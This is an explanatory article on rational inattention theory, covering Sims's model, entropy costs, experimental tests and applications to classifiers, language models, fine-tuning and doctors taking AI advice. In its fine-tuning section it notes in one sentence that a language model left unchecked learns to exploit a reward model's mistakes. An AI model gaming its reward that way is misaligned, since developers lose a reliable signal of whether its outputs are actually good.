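# Rational Inattention Applied to AI Agents and Human Oversight

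## Sims's model of an agent with limited attention

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how people make decisions when they have access to more information than they can take in. It assumes that people pay attention to whatever best serves their goals, and it measures how much they notice using the mathematics that Claude Shannon published in 1948 for communication lines. Economists developed the theory to explain the behaviour of consumers, firms and investors. Researchers have since applied it to AI systems and to the people who take advice from those systems or check their work.

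Christopher Sims (1942–2026), a macroeconomist who taught at Princeton University from 1999 and shared the 2011 Nobel prize in economics with Thomas Sargent, sketched the idea in 1998 and worked it out in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). He was addressing an old puzzle in macroeconomics. When news hits one part of an economy, prices and spending elsewhere respond slowly and smoothly, yet each also has a jitter of its own. Standard models of the time assumed that people respond to news at once and without error. Economists patched those models by adding a cost of changing a price, or a delay before information arrives. But a cost of changing a price smooths all of that price's movements, including the jitter. Sims argued in *Rational inattention* (2005) that such devices reproduce the observed pattern only through elaborate schemes that are hard to connect to anything observable.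 He started instead from the ordinary fact that most people come across far more relevant information every day than they act on.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

To turn this into a model, Sims needed a measure of how much a person has taken in. Shannon's entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. For outcomes with probabilities $p_k$, it equals $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its result is easier to guess.

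Now suppose that a fair coin lands out of the listener's sight and a friend calls the result, correctly 90% of the time. On hearing "heads", the listener puts the chance of heads at 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the call has removed 0.53 bits. That expected fall in entropy is the mutual information between the call and the coin.

The friend acts as what Shannon called a channel, whose output is related to its input but may be garbled. A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it can carry in a given time, whatever the message. Sims treated a person as a channel of this kind. The input is what the person could see, the output is what the person does, and the mutual information between them cannot exceed a capacity κ per period.

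Sims limits his theory to information that is already available but that people fail to use. Bits do not measure the expense of producing new information. For example, a drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the odds were even beforehand, each yields one bit, but the trial costs far more for reasons unrelated to the limits of the executive's mind.

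### Tracking a moving target

The cleanest case has an agent who tries to keep an action close to some target and loses utility in proportion to the square of the miss. Before looking, the agent's belief about the target (the prior) is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$. After looking, the belief (the posterior) has variance $\sigma_1^2$. The entropy of a normal distribution is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so the fall in entropy depends only on the ratio of the two variances, and the capacity limit becomes

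$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} \le \kappa, \qquad\text{so at best}\qquad \sigma_1^2 = 2^{-2\kappa}\,\sigma_0^2 .$$

One bit removes 75% of the variance. A second bit removes 75% of what is left, for a total of about 94%. No finite number of bits removes all the variance, because a real number has infinitely many digits.

With squared losses and a normal prior, the best use of the capacity is a signal equal to the target plus normally distributed noise. Let the target follow a random walk, moving each period by an unpredictable step. The agent's estimate then follows

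$$\hat x_t = \hat x_{t-1} + \theta\,(x_t + \text{noise}_t - \hat x_{t-1}), \qquad \theta = 1 - 2^{-2\kappa}.$$

On average, the agent closes the fraction θ of the remaining gap each period. *Consumption Dynamics under Information Processing Constraints* (Luo 2008) gives the same weight as $1-e^{-2\kappa}$, with κ in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With half a bit per period, the agent closes 50% of the gap left by a sudden jump after one period, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. With a tenth of a bit, getting halfway takes five periods. People have far more capacity than this in total, but Sims's explanation of inertia requires that they devote only a small part of it to economic variables.

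The agent in this setup could jump the whole distance at once without penalty. It goes only part of the way because it cannot tell how much of what it perceived was news and how much was its own error. The error enters the action with the same weight θ as the news and then fades gradually, so each agent's behaviour is both late and noisy. If agents' errors are independent, they largely cancel in the aggregate and leave a smooth, delayed response.

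Older models of people reading noisy signals also produce delay, but in those models the economist specifies the noise in advance. In Sims's model, the noise follows from what the agent wants and how much information it can process, so it changes when the environment does.

Sims applied this model to saving. In the permanent-income model, a consumer spends a fixed share of lifetime resources each period and adjusts spending fully as soon as news about income arrives. A consumer with limited capacity spends the same share of *perceived* lifetime resources. Sims solved the case in which income shocks are independent from one period to the next, and Luo extended it to general income processes. Spending initially responds to a shock by a fraction θ of a fully informed consumer's response, and the rest of the response builds up later. The response eventually slightly exceeds that of a fully informed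 consumer, because a consumer who was slow to spend a windfall has earned interest on it. In Luo's numerical examples, the welfare loss was trivial even when capacity was fairly tight. This makes the theory more plausible, because people have little reason to overcome a limit that barely reduces their welfare.

### Putting a price on information

A fixed capacity describes a modem better than a person, who can usually concentrate harder when something important comes up. Most later work therefore lets the agent process as much as it likes at a price. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, take this as the benchmark form. The agent chooses how its action $y$ will depend on the state of the world $x$ so as to maximise

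$$E[U(y,x)] - \lambda\, I(y;x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and the information price λ is the utility the agent gives up per unit of it. The first term, before the subtraction, is decision quality.

In a single problem, the two versions give the same behaviour, since every capacity corresponds to some λ. They differ when an agent faces several problems. Under a fixed capacity, attention to one problem leaves less for the others. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a model of financial contagion in which investors turn to a market in distress and neglect a healthy one. With a constant penalty per bit, the two markets would be unrelated. Researchers can therefore test which version fits people or a neural network, and some have tried this on a neural network.

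The price also makes it possible for the agent to learn nothing. Return to the tracking problem and let $L$ be the expected loss from ignoring the target altogether. The optimal share of variance to remove is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\lambda}{2L}\right),$$

with λ per nat. If $L$ is 1 and λ is 0.5, the agent removes 75% of the variance, which is one bit's worth. If λ is 2 or more, the agent does not look at all. Since $L$ grows with the stakes and with how volatile the target is, attention should too. There is some evidence for this outside the laboratory. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that people's economic expectations adjusted faster during the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s than in the calmer years that followed.

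### Choosing among a few options

Many decisions have no scale to slide along. An employer hires an applicant or doesn't. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), solved this case. If $P(i)$ is the probability of choosing option $i$ averaged over all states, the probability of choosing it in state $x$ is

$$P(i\mid x) = \frac{P(i)\,e^{U(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P(j)\,e^{U(j,x)/\lambda}} .$$

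The exponential term favours options with high payoffs in the actual state, and its effect is stronger when information is easy to acquire. $P(i)$ favours options that looked good beforehand, and it dominates when information is hard to acquire. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The weights $P(i)$ are part of the solution and must match the average choice probabilities that result from the agent's plan for what to look at. When all options look alike in advance, the weights cancel and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, which is widely used in applied research on choice. The usual derivation of the logit assumes that random noise in people's tastes follows one particular distribution, for which Matějka and McKay found no clear economic or psychological justification.

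Take an employer for whom a good hire is worth +1, a bad hire −1 and a rejection 0, and set λ at 1. The rule then gives these results for different prior chances that an applicant is good:

| Prior chance that the applicant is good | Share hired | Bad applicants hired | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 60% | 72% | 48% | 13% |
| 70% | 93% | 84% | 3% |
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

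A slightly better pool changes which mistakes the employer makes. At a prior of 60%, the employer reads applications in a way that rarely misses a good candidate, but this means accepting almost half of the bad ones. In the first three rows, a hired applicant is good 73% of the time and a rejected one 27% of the time. The prior changes how often the employer reaches each of these two beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. Once the prior passes 73%, the employer is already more confident that an applicant is good than reading would have made it, so it stops reading.

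The general condition, which Maćkowiak and colleagues take from later work by Caplin, Dean and Leahy, compares each option with the mix that the agent is already choosing. The agent never chooses option $i$ if

$$E_x\!\left[\frac{e^{U(i,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_j P(j)\,e^{U(j,x)/\lambda}}\right] < 1,$$

and for every option that the agent does sometimes choose, the average is exactly 1. In the hiring example, rejection drops out when the prior exceeds $e^{1/\lambda}/(1+e^{1/\lambda})$. That is 73% at λ = 1 and 98% at λ = 0.25, and the same arithmetic applies to a reviewer who stops reading an AI system's output. Engh (2026) has since re-derived both results with the mathematics of optimal transport and extended them to arbitrary sets of options.

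The rule implies that an optimal agent never holds two different beliefs that lead to the same action, since telling them apart would waste attention. The agent also doesn't distinguish between duplicate options. If someone takes the train half the time and the bus half the time, they will still take the train half the time after a second identical bus is added, whereas the standard logit formula implausibly gives each vehicle a one-third chance.

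The agent may use only a few points on a scale even when it could pick any of them. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, showed that a saver's best plan can involve only a discrete set of spending levels. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of a shop that alternates between a regular price and a sale price.

In one field experiment, people adjusted their reading in roughly this way. Bartoš and colleagues, whose study Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, answered job and apartment advertisements under invented names and recorded whether the recipient opened the applicant's résumé or website. Employers, who reject most applicants, looked less closely at applicants from negatively stereotyped groups, while landlords, who accept most, looked at them more closely. In both markets, recipients looked more closely at the applicants for whom doing so was most likely to change the decision,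 and this made rejection of the stereotyped group more likely.

### The dispute over the entropy cost

The exact results above, such as the logit form and the 73% threshold, depend on measuring attention by mutual information. A looser model, costly learning, assumes only that people weigh the benefit of better decisions against some cost of learning. Experimenters have tested the two separately and found much more support for the looser one.

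Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of red and blue balls and paid them for choosing an action that suited the number of red ones. Subjects knew the odds in advance and had no time limit, so they could have been right every time by counting, but they were not. In the first of four experiments, adding an option made subjects choose an existing option more often. This cannot happen if people give the screen a fixed amount of attention and then choose with noise, but it can if the new option makes the screen worth looking at and what people see favours the old option.

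The second experiment varied the reward. Dean and Neligh found that 81% of subjects did not significantly violate the conditions that hold under any cost of learning. But accuracy rose with the reward more slowly than the entropy cost predicts. Under that cost, the log-odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward, so someone who is right 73% of the time at one reward should be right 88% of the time at double the reward and 98% of the time at four times the reward.

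A third experiment varied the prior and gave mixed support to the prediction that posteriors do not change with it. Mutual information does not depend on how close together two states are, so if the payoffs are the same, telling 51 red balls from 50 should be no harder than telling 60 from 50. Subjects in the fourth experiment found it harder. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), still concludes that the data are inconsistent with costs linear in Shannon entropy.

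Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, asked people to say whether a screen held 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, at many different rewards. Over 85% behaved consistently with having some cost of learning. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because subjects who perform equally well at every reward pass the test trivially, and only just over half did better when the reward rose. Among those who did, a cost based on mutual information or a generalisation of it called Tsallis entropy fitted best for about two-thirds. A fixed cost, incurred once for looking at all, fitted best for a quarter, and a cost of making a normally distributed signal more precise fitted best for about a seventh.

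Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence that the costs are real in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*. They inferred the cost of attention from how the quality of choices rose with the incentive, much as one can infer a firm's costs from how much it supplies at each price. The method does not assume a shape for the cost. Their estimates correlated closely with how long people took to decide.

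Most of the alternative cost functions address one of the failures in the ball experiments. Replacing Shannon's entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty, or raising mutual information to a power, can slow the response to rewards. To make similar states harder to tell apart, Hébert and Woodford group states into overlapping neighbourhoods and let the cost of distinguishing two states depend on the neighbourhoods they share. Dean and Neligh's best-fitting models combine neighbourhoods with one of the two fixes for rewards. The alternatives need extra parameters, whereas the Shannon version has only λ.

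Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark but concede that it is not universally valid. Their main argument, from coding theory, is that if a person can ask any question in any order, the expected number of answers needed is proportional to mutual information. Someone looking at a screen of balls cannot ask which colour has more, and has to count or estimate. If the screen displayed the totals as numerals, 49 against 51 would be as easy as 10 against 90. This seems to explain the results of the ball experiments. But it also narrows the theory a good deal, because the exact formulas then hold only where the agent can get information in any form it likes. Sims's 2010 survey gives the example of an oil prospector, who has to drill a test well and cannot choose to get a partial answer instead.

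They also point out that many predictions, such as more attention to more important things, hold under different cost functions, but others do not. Whether investors spread their attention over many assets or specialise in a few depends on the shape of the cost function, and the number of equilibria in a game can depend on it too.

Another worry is how someone with limited attention could work out the best way to allocate it. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the model describes habits learned through many repetitions, like those of a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day and knows where to look. They expect it to fit poorly when a driver has to react to a car spinning out of control ahead. Repetition also doesn't always produce the predicted habits. Investors can check their accounts every day, but they log in less after the market falls and when expected volatility is high,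 although the theory predicts that they would log in more at those times.

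## Testing and building AI systems as inattentive agents

Rational inattention is easier to test in a neural network than in a person, because an experimenter can only guess at everything a person wants. A network's developer specifies the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimises, and can change it and retrain the network. A researcher can then compare thousands of the network's predictions with the right answers.

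### A pneumonia classifier with three loss functions

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, ran this experiment with CheXNeXt, a neural network from 2018 that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays. They used 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% carried a pneumonia label, and took the labels as correct. For each X-ray the network gives a score $a$ between 0 and 1, and its loss is

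$$-\beta\log a \ \text{ if the patient has pneumonia}, \qquad -(1-\beta)\log(1-a)\ \text{ if not}.$$

A high weight β penalizes missed cases more heavily than false alarms. Developers often choose a high weight when cases are rare, since a network can otherwise do well by giving almost everyone a low score. The network's original developers used a weight of about 0.99, which penalizes a missed case 99 times as heavily as a comparable false alarm. Caplin and colleagues retrained it at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. They averaged each X-ray's score over 96 trained networks at each weight to even out the randomness of training.

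They began by checking whether the scores suit the loss function. Suppose the network's information puts the chance of pneumonia at γ. The score that minimises expected loss is then

$$a = \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\beta-\gamma+2\beta\gamma}.$$

The best score, expressed as odds, equals the believed odds of pneumonia times β/(1 − β), which is 1 at β = 0.5 and 99 at β = 0.99. A believed chance of 5% has odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying by 99 gives odds of about 5.2 to 1, or a score of 84%.

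| Believed chance of pneumonia | Best score at β = 0.7 | At β = 0.9 | At β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 50% |
| 5% | 11% | 32% | 84% |
| 20% | 37% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |

When Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores into ten groups and compared each group's average with its actual pneumonia rate, the points lay very close to these curves. The network therefore scored X-rays as if it formed beliefs by Bayes' rule and then chose the best score for its loss function. Some networks would fail this test, since large image classifiers are often overconfident. The averaging over many networks probably helped here.

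A doctor who read the 84% score as the chance of pneumonia would overstate that chance nearly seventeenfold. Even an X-ray that looks exactly average, with a 1.27% chance of pneumonia, gets a score of 56%. This loss function rewards inflated scores. The inflation doesn't change the order of patients from most to least suspicious, and a developer can recover the probabilities by dividing the odds by 99, but must do so before a person reads the score.

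Caplin and colleagues then tested fixed capacity. Whatever the network learned under a weight of 0.7, it could also have learned under 0.99, because the architecture and the images were the same. If it picks the best of what it can learn, each version should do at least as well on its own loss function as the other two versions do. To compare only what the versions had learned, they converted each version's scores back into beliefs, and the beliefs into the best scores for each loss function. The average losses, in hundredths, were:

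| Loss function | Version trained at 0.7 | Version trained at 0.9 | Version trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| β = 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| β = 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The version trained at 0.7 performs best in every row, including the two where another version was trained for exactly that loss. The test rejects the hypothesis of fixed capacity (p = 0.001).

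This result is evidence against a limit like the one in Sims's 2003 paper, where the set of permitted signals stays the same when the stakes change. The argument above does not depend on the limit's size or on measuring it in bits, so the result is evidence against any fixed set of things the network can learn.

The gaps are small. On the 0.99 loss function, the 0.7 version improves on the 0.99 version by less than 0.4%. It is fairer to compare this improvement with how much the network gains from using the X-rays at all. Giving every patient the best single score that can be chosen without the images would produce a loss of about 1.54 hundredths. The 0.99 version reduces this to 1.370 hundredths, and the extra improvement from the 0.7 version is about 3% of that reduction.

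Costly learning can explain the failure, because the version that learned more may also have had a higher cost of learning. Nobody observes that cost, but the explanation can still be tested by calculating the total loss if two versions swapped what they learned, or if all three rotated it. The total cost of learning would stay the same, so if a swap or rotation lowered the total loss, no cost function could explain why the network didn't learn that way. In the data, none did, so the results are consistent with costly learning.

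It passed narrowly. Using the 0.9 version's information for the 0.7 loss function adds 2.548 hundred-thousandths to the loss, and the reverse subtracts 2.529. The difference is about two ten-millionths, less than the rounding in the table above. When Caplin and colleagues resampled the data, the condition held in 53% of the samples. They defend the power of the test on the grounds that any other matching of versions to loss functions would have failed. But this is true whenever the condition holds strictly, because the condition requires the actual matching to have the lowest total loss of the six possible ones, and a random matching would pass one time in six.

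The evidence against fixed capacity is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for costly learning. Passing the test of costly learning also doesn't support Matějka and McKay's exact formulas, because Caplin and colleagues tested costly learning in general and left Shannon's measure for later work.

CheXNeXt's developers set no explicit cost of learning, but an earlier version of *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) identifies a possible source in code that uses the loss to decide how long training continues. In this experiment, the program took smaller training steps each time the loss on a separate set of images stopped improving, and it ended training early on the same basis. The weights also change how much is at stake in learning. Because β and 1 − β sum to one and few patients have pneumonia, the average weight on an X-ray is about 0.31 at β = 0.7 and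 only 0.02 at β = 0.99, so an agent that found learning costly would learn less at 0.99.

A less flattering reading is that training is an imperfect search that works worse when 1.3% of the images carry more than half of the weight. Caplin and colleagues call their costs "pseudo-costs" because they need not match any real expense, so the term can cover this reading too. On either reading, the weight that works best in training may differ from the real cost of errors. The 2022 version argues that someone who minds a missed case 99 times as much as a false alarm may still do better to train with equal weights and apply the factor of 99 afterwards, when deciding which patients to follow up.

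### Language models with unknown utilities

With an off-the-shelf language model, the researcher no longer knows what the model is trying to minimise on the task at hand. Developers trained it to predict text, not to grade insults, so a researcher has to infer its utility from its answers. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, search for utilities and learning costs that would make a model's answers optimal. They impose two conditions:

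- Take all the cases in which the model gave a particular answer. No other answer, given in all of those cases, may have a higher average utility.
- Compare the model's behaviour in several environments. The model may not gain by using in one environment the information it gathered in another, after subtracting the cost of learning.

These are essentially the conditions from the X-ray experiment, except that the utilities are unknown and may differ between environments.

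In one experiment, a system built on Meta's LLaMA model rated online comments on a scale from 0 (not hateful) to 5 (most toxic). From 200 pairs of true and assigned levels, Jain and Krishnamurthy inferred utilities that were higher for correct or nearly correct ratings, and highest for recognising level 5. In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read Amazon reviews and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reviewer would recommend the product. The true state was whether the product was good or bad, judged by its average rating, and each star rating was treated as a separate environment. The inferred utilities hardly differed between good and bad products for one-star reviews, and the difference grew with the number of stars. Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that language models act as rationally inattentive agents.

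The experiments don't support that much. A star rating changes the text the model reads but not what the model gains from a right answer, so the second experiment never varied the incentive. In the hate-speech system, the language model only answered questions about a comment, such as whether it indicated violence. A separate program applied Bayes' rule to those answers and picked the level with the lowest expected cost, so the program optimises by design.

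A bigger problem is that almost any behaviour satisfies the two conditions when the researcher may choose the utilities freely. Let $p(x\mid u)$ be the share of cases with true state $x$ among those where the model answered $u$, and set the utility of answering $u$ in state $x$ to $\log p(x\mid u)$. Replacing answer $u$ by some other answer $v$ then changes average utility by

$$\sum_x p(x\mid u)\,\log\frac{p(x\mid v)}{p(x\mid u)} \le 0 .$$

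The sum is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative. So switching answers never helps, whatever the answers were. If the cost of learning in each environment is the mutual information between states and answers, the same inequality rules out any gain from using one environment's information in another. A squared-error score gives the same result where some shares are zero. A model that called every harmless comment toxic and every toxic comment harmless would also pass, given utilities that reward those errors.

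Jain and Krishnamurthy recognise part of this, noting that trivial utilities can pass, so they look for the utilities that satisfy the conditions by the widest margin. That excludes a utility of zero for everything, but not the logarithmic one. The inferred utilities may still usefully summarise which mistakes a model makes.

Jain and Krishnamurthy motivate the theory partly by an analogy with self-attention, which they call a special type of rational inattention. Self-attention is the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) weighs the other words in a text as it processes each one. The formulas do look alike, because self-attention turns relevance scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, much as the choice rule does with utilities. But the weights always add up to one, and the network saves nothing by giving a word less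 weight, since it computes a score even for words it mostly ignores. Nothing in the mechanism limits or penalizes the mutual information between the text and the answer. The evidence of costly learning is also better for CheXNeXt, a convolutional network without self-attention. Their other motivation, that a larger model or a longer input gives better answers at a higher price, is more convincing, though a person usually makes that trade-off.

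Caplin and colleagues argue that a network can be modelled as weighing costs against benefits even if it doesn't really do so, just as economists model people "as if" they optimise without describing their neurons. Modern networks are also too complicated to analyse piece by piece, so it is reasonable to ask only whether a simple model matches their behaviour. A match is useful evidence when the behaviour could have failed to fit the model, as it failed to fit the fixed-capacity model, but it is little help when the researcher picks the utilities after seeing the answers.

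Language models pose a further difficulty because their behaviour shifts with the wording of a question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models allocated budgets, made moral choices and updated beliefs. The models looked rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and the results varied with the prompt, the model and its version. Rawat regards such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. An "as if" model can still be valid, but only as a description of one language model under one kind of prompt.

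LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and in these experiments they judged short texts. A current AI agent has far more opportunities to be inattentive, since it decides which files to open, which searches to run and when to stop checking. The results for X-rays and product reviews can't replace a direct test, which would hold the task fixed, vary the reward for accuracy or the penalty for each look, and record how the agent's errors change, as Dean and Neligh did with people.

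### Charging a system for information

A developer can also train an agent to be inattentive by penalizing it for the information it uses. In an early example, *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) trained a simulated manager to set wages using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The manager's reward was profit minus λ for every bit of mutual information between its observations and the wages it set. Mutual information is hard to calculate in such a simulation, so they trained another network to tell real pairs of observation and wage from randomly shuffled pairs. The easier the real pairs are to spot, the more the wages depend on the observations.

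With a single worker, a higher λ made wages depend less on output. Profit fell, but over some range of λ the worker was better off. The manager also attended less to a worker who chose effort erratically, because incentives had less influence on that worker.

In a longer simulation with four workers of unknown ability, the effect depended on what the manager ignored. Each worker's output per hour was the sum of ability and effort. Inattention to individual output narrowed the wage gap between more and less able workers. Inattention to effort had a worse effect. Because the manager could mistake hard work for ability, workers put in extra effort in the hope of a higher wage later, but did that extra work essentially for free.

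The programmers built the attention penalty into this system, so its behaviour is not evidence that AI systems are inattentive by nature. But one comparison by Mu and colleagues is relevant to how developers train language models. They compared their mutual-information penalty with entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards a program for keeping its actions random. A manager can always pay nothing, which takes no attention, so inattention alone should never push profit below what paying nothing would earn. As λ rose, profit fell towards that level under the mutual-information penalty, but soon fell below it under entropy regularisation. Entropy regularisation penalises departures from a fixed, uniform spread of actions, whereas the mutual-information penalty applies to departures from the manager's own average behaviour, which the manager can adjust.

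### The resemblance to fine-tuning

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model to produce responses that score well with a reward model, itself trained on people's comparisons of responses. Left alone, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, λ times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's responses and those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. Rawat gives the optimal result for a prompt $s$ and response $y$ as

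$$\pi^*(y\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\, e^{r(s,y)/\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the reward. This has the same form as Matějka and McKay's rule, with the reference model in place of the average choice probabilities $P(i)$. The difference is that the reference model stays fixed, whereas a rationally inattentive agent chooses $P(i)$ along with everything else. Mutual information is the average KL divergence between what the agent does in each state and what it does on average.

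In the hiring example, if λ stays at 1 and the reference is fixed at a 50% chance of hiring, the employer hires 73% of good applicants and 27% of bad ones, however good the pool is. This employer never drops an option that the reference allows, whereas a rationally inattentive employer stops reading once the pool is good enough.

A KL penalty depends on how far a model's answers depart from those of a reference model, not on how much information about the prompt the model uses. Consider a language model that answers every prompt with the same refusal. It uses no information about the prompt, so its mutual-information cost is zero, but its KL penalty is large if the reference model seldom refuses. A model identical to the reference has no KL penalty, however closely its answers follow the prompt. It would therefore be a mistake to call a fine-tuned model rationally inattentive because of the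 shared formula.

### Deciding whether to ask

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) adds an information cost to communication between language models. When one model hands a task to another, the receiver may misread it, and different receivers misread different messages. In the paper, failure rates varied by a factor of 4 to 13 across receivers. The proposed sender starts with a probability for each type of receiver it might be addressing, based on past responses. It drafts up to four rewrites of its message, discards any that change the meaning, and estimates the expected loss from sending each remaining version. Before sending, it can also ask the receiver a test question, at a cost.

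The sender asks only if

$$V_0 - V_\xi - c_\xi > 0,$$

where $V_0$ is the lowest expected loss without asking, $V_\xi$ is the expected loss after hearing the answer to question ξ and choosing the best message, and $c_\xi$ is the cost of asking. A question that identifies the receiver perfectly is worth nothing if the sender would send the same message anyway. This follows the logic by which a rationally inattentive agent never pays to distinguish beliefs that lead to the same action. Yang and colleagues also solve a version closer to Sims's, in which at most $B$ nats of information about the receiver may influence the message. The best achievable reduction in loss rises with $B$ at a diminishing rate, and it sets an upper limit on the value of any question that yields that much information.

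In their experiment, this rule did better than asking at random or asking the most informative question, at the same cost, but the gain was tiny. Misunderstandings fell from 3.84% to 3.79% while the sender asked in 18.2% of cases, or roughly 360 questions for each misunderstanding avoided. Rewriting the message cut misunderstandings by 44%, mostly through repairs that helped every receiver. A sender has little reason to find out who the receiver is when one clear message suits nearly everyone.

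## A person who receives AI advice before deciding

A doctor can read an algorithm's risk score in a second and act on it at once, or first take the time and effort to read the patient's records and order more tests. In a model of rational inattention, the doctor chooses how much to check based on what they already believe. The score can change those beliefs, and therefore how much the doctor checks. If the doctor checks less, the final decision could be worse than it would have been without the score.

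### A yes-or-no question

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) analyzes a simple case in which a person has to answer yes or no about a state that is either good or bad. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each nat of information the person processes subtracts λ. Before the person looks, a machine examines part of the evidence without error, which subtracts nothing. A negative finding means that the state is bad, so the person has nothing left to judge. A positive finding raises the chance that the state is good but leaves the rest of the evidence for the person to judge.

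Without the machine, this is the employer's hiring problem again: at λ = 1, the person is right 73% of the time when the case is worth studying, and otherwise just picks the likelier answer. For a prior chance μ that the state is good, accuracy is therefore

$$A(\mu) = \max\left(1-\mu,\ \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}},\ \mu\right).$$

This curve is flat in the middle and rises towards both ends. It is convex, which means that the average of its values at several beliefs is never lower than its value at the average belief. Advice moves a person from one belief to one of several possible beliefs that average out to the original, so it cannot lower accuracy on average.

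The machine can still make one type of error more common. Suppose that half of all applicants are good, λ is 1, and an applicant with a positive finding has a 70% chance of being good. The machine rules out 29% of applicants, and the employer's accuracy rises from 73% to 81%. Wrongly rejected applicants fall from 13.4% of all cases to 1.3%, but wrongly accepted ones rise from 13.4% to 17.9% because, as in the hiring example, a better pool makes the employer more lenient. If the person reading the applications treats both errors alike, but a bad hire harms the firm more than 2.7 times as much as a missed good one, the firm is worse off with the machine.

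The machine can also make the person work harder. If λ stays at 1 and only 20% of applicants are good, an employer without the machine rejects them all unread. If a positive finding from the machine raises an applicant's chance of being good to 50%, the employer reads those applications, and the information processed rises from zero to an average of 0.04 nats per applicant. At λ = 0.25, the employer would have read every application anyway. The machine then rules out 60% of applicants, and the average falls from 0.41 nats to 0.24. Boyacı and colleagues show more generally that effort rises only when λ is high, which they interpret as time pressure or multitasking, and only when a positive finding leaves the person less certain than before.

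The analysis also covers a person who only partly trusts the machine. Accuracy still never falls, but either type of error can now become more common.

### When advice stops the checking

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) extends the reassuring result about accuracy to every problem with two states, whatever the actions and payoffs. With two states, every belief is a point on a line between "certainly bad" and "certainly good". The only question is which state is true, so advice can move the person along the line and change how much they learn, but it can't turn their attention to a different question.

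The proof covers a broad family of costs, including Shannon's, in which the cost of learning is the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Under such a cost, a person who is nearly certain can remove the remaining doubt at little cost. Many real checks have a fixed cost instead. A blood test, for example, costs the same whatever the doctor expects it to show. Suppose a test always gives the right answer and costs 0.2, and a right decision is worth 1. With no advice and even odds, the doctor orders the test and is always right. With advice that is right 85% of the time, the doctor would gain only 0.15 from testing, so she skips the test and is right 85% of the time. Advice can therefore lower decision quality even on a yes-or-no question when the cost of checking is fixed.

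With three states, advice can do harm even under Shannon's cost. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to treat each patient. Treatment is worth 1 for low-risk patients, −3 for contraindicated patients, whom it would hurt, and 3 for severe patients. Withholding treatment is worth 0, and λ is 1. The prior chance is 30% that a patient is low-risk, 60% that they are contraindicated and 10% that they are severe. Treating everyone would lose 1.2 per patient on average, so the doctor examines patients and treats 23% of them. An AI system then identifies exactly which patients are severe.

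| Patient | Share | Treated without advice | Treated with advice | Value without advice | Value with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 44% | 0% | 0.133 | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 60% | 1.4% | 0% | −0.026 | 0 |
| Severe | 10% | 86% | 100% | 0.257 | 0.300 |
| All | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0.364 | 0.300 |

After the AI system has picked out the severe patients, a third of the rest are low-risk and two-thirds are contraindicated. Under Matějka and McKay's rule, the doctor drops treatment as an option if the average of $e^{U/\lambda}$ for treatment is below 1. Here it is $\tfrac13 e^{1} + \tfrac23 e^{-3} \approx 0.94$, so the doctor treats none of these patients and stops examining them. The doctor had examined patients mainly because some were severe, and low-risk patients had benefited from the same examinations.

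Decision quality falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. The doctor's utility net of effort nevertheless rises from 0.120 to 0.300, because the doctor no longer spends the 0.244 in effort that examining patients had required. Under Shannon's cost, free advice never lowers the recipient's net utility, though Chen and colleagues give an example with another cost function in which it does. A hospital or a patient cares about the decision and doesn't bear the doctor's effort, so the doctor's satisfaction with an AI tool is weak evidence that it improves care.

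In this example, advice can do harm even if the doctor keeps examining patients. At λ = 0.5, under the same formulas, the doctor still examines patients but treats only 69% of those at low risk, compared with 79% without advice. Decision quality falls from 0.533 to 0.505.

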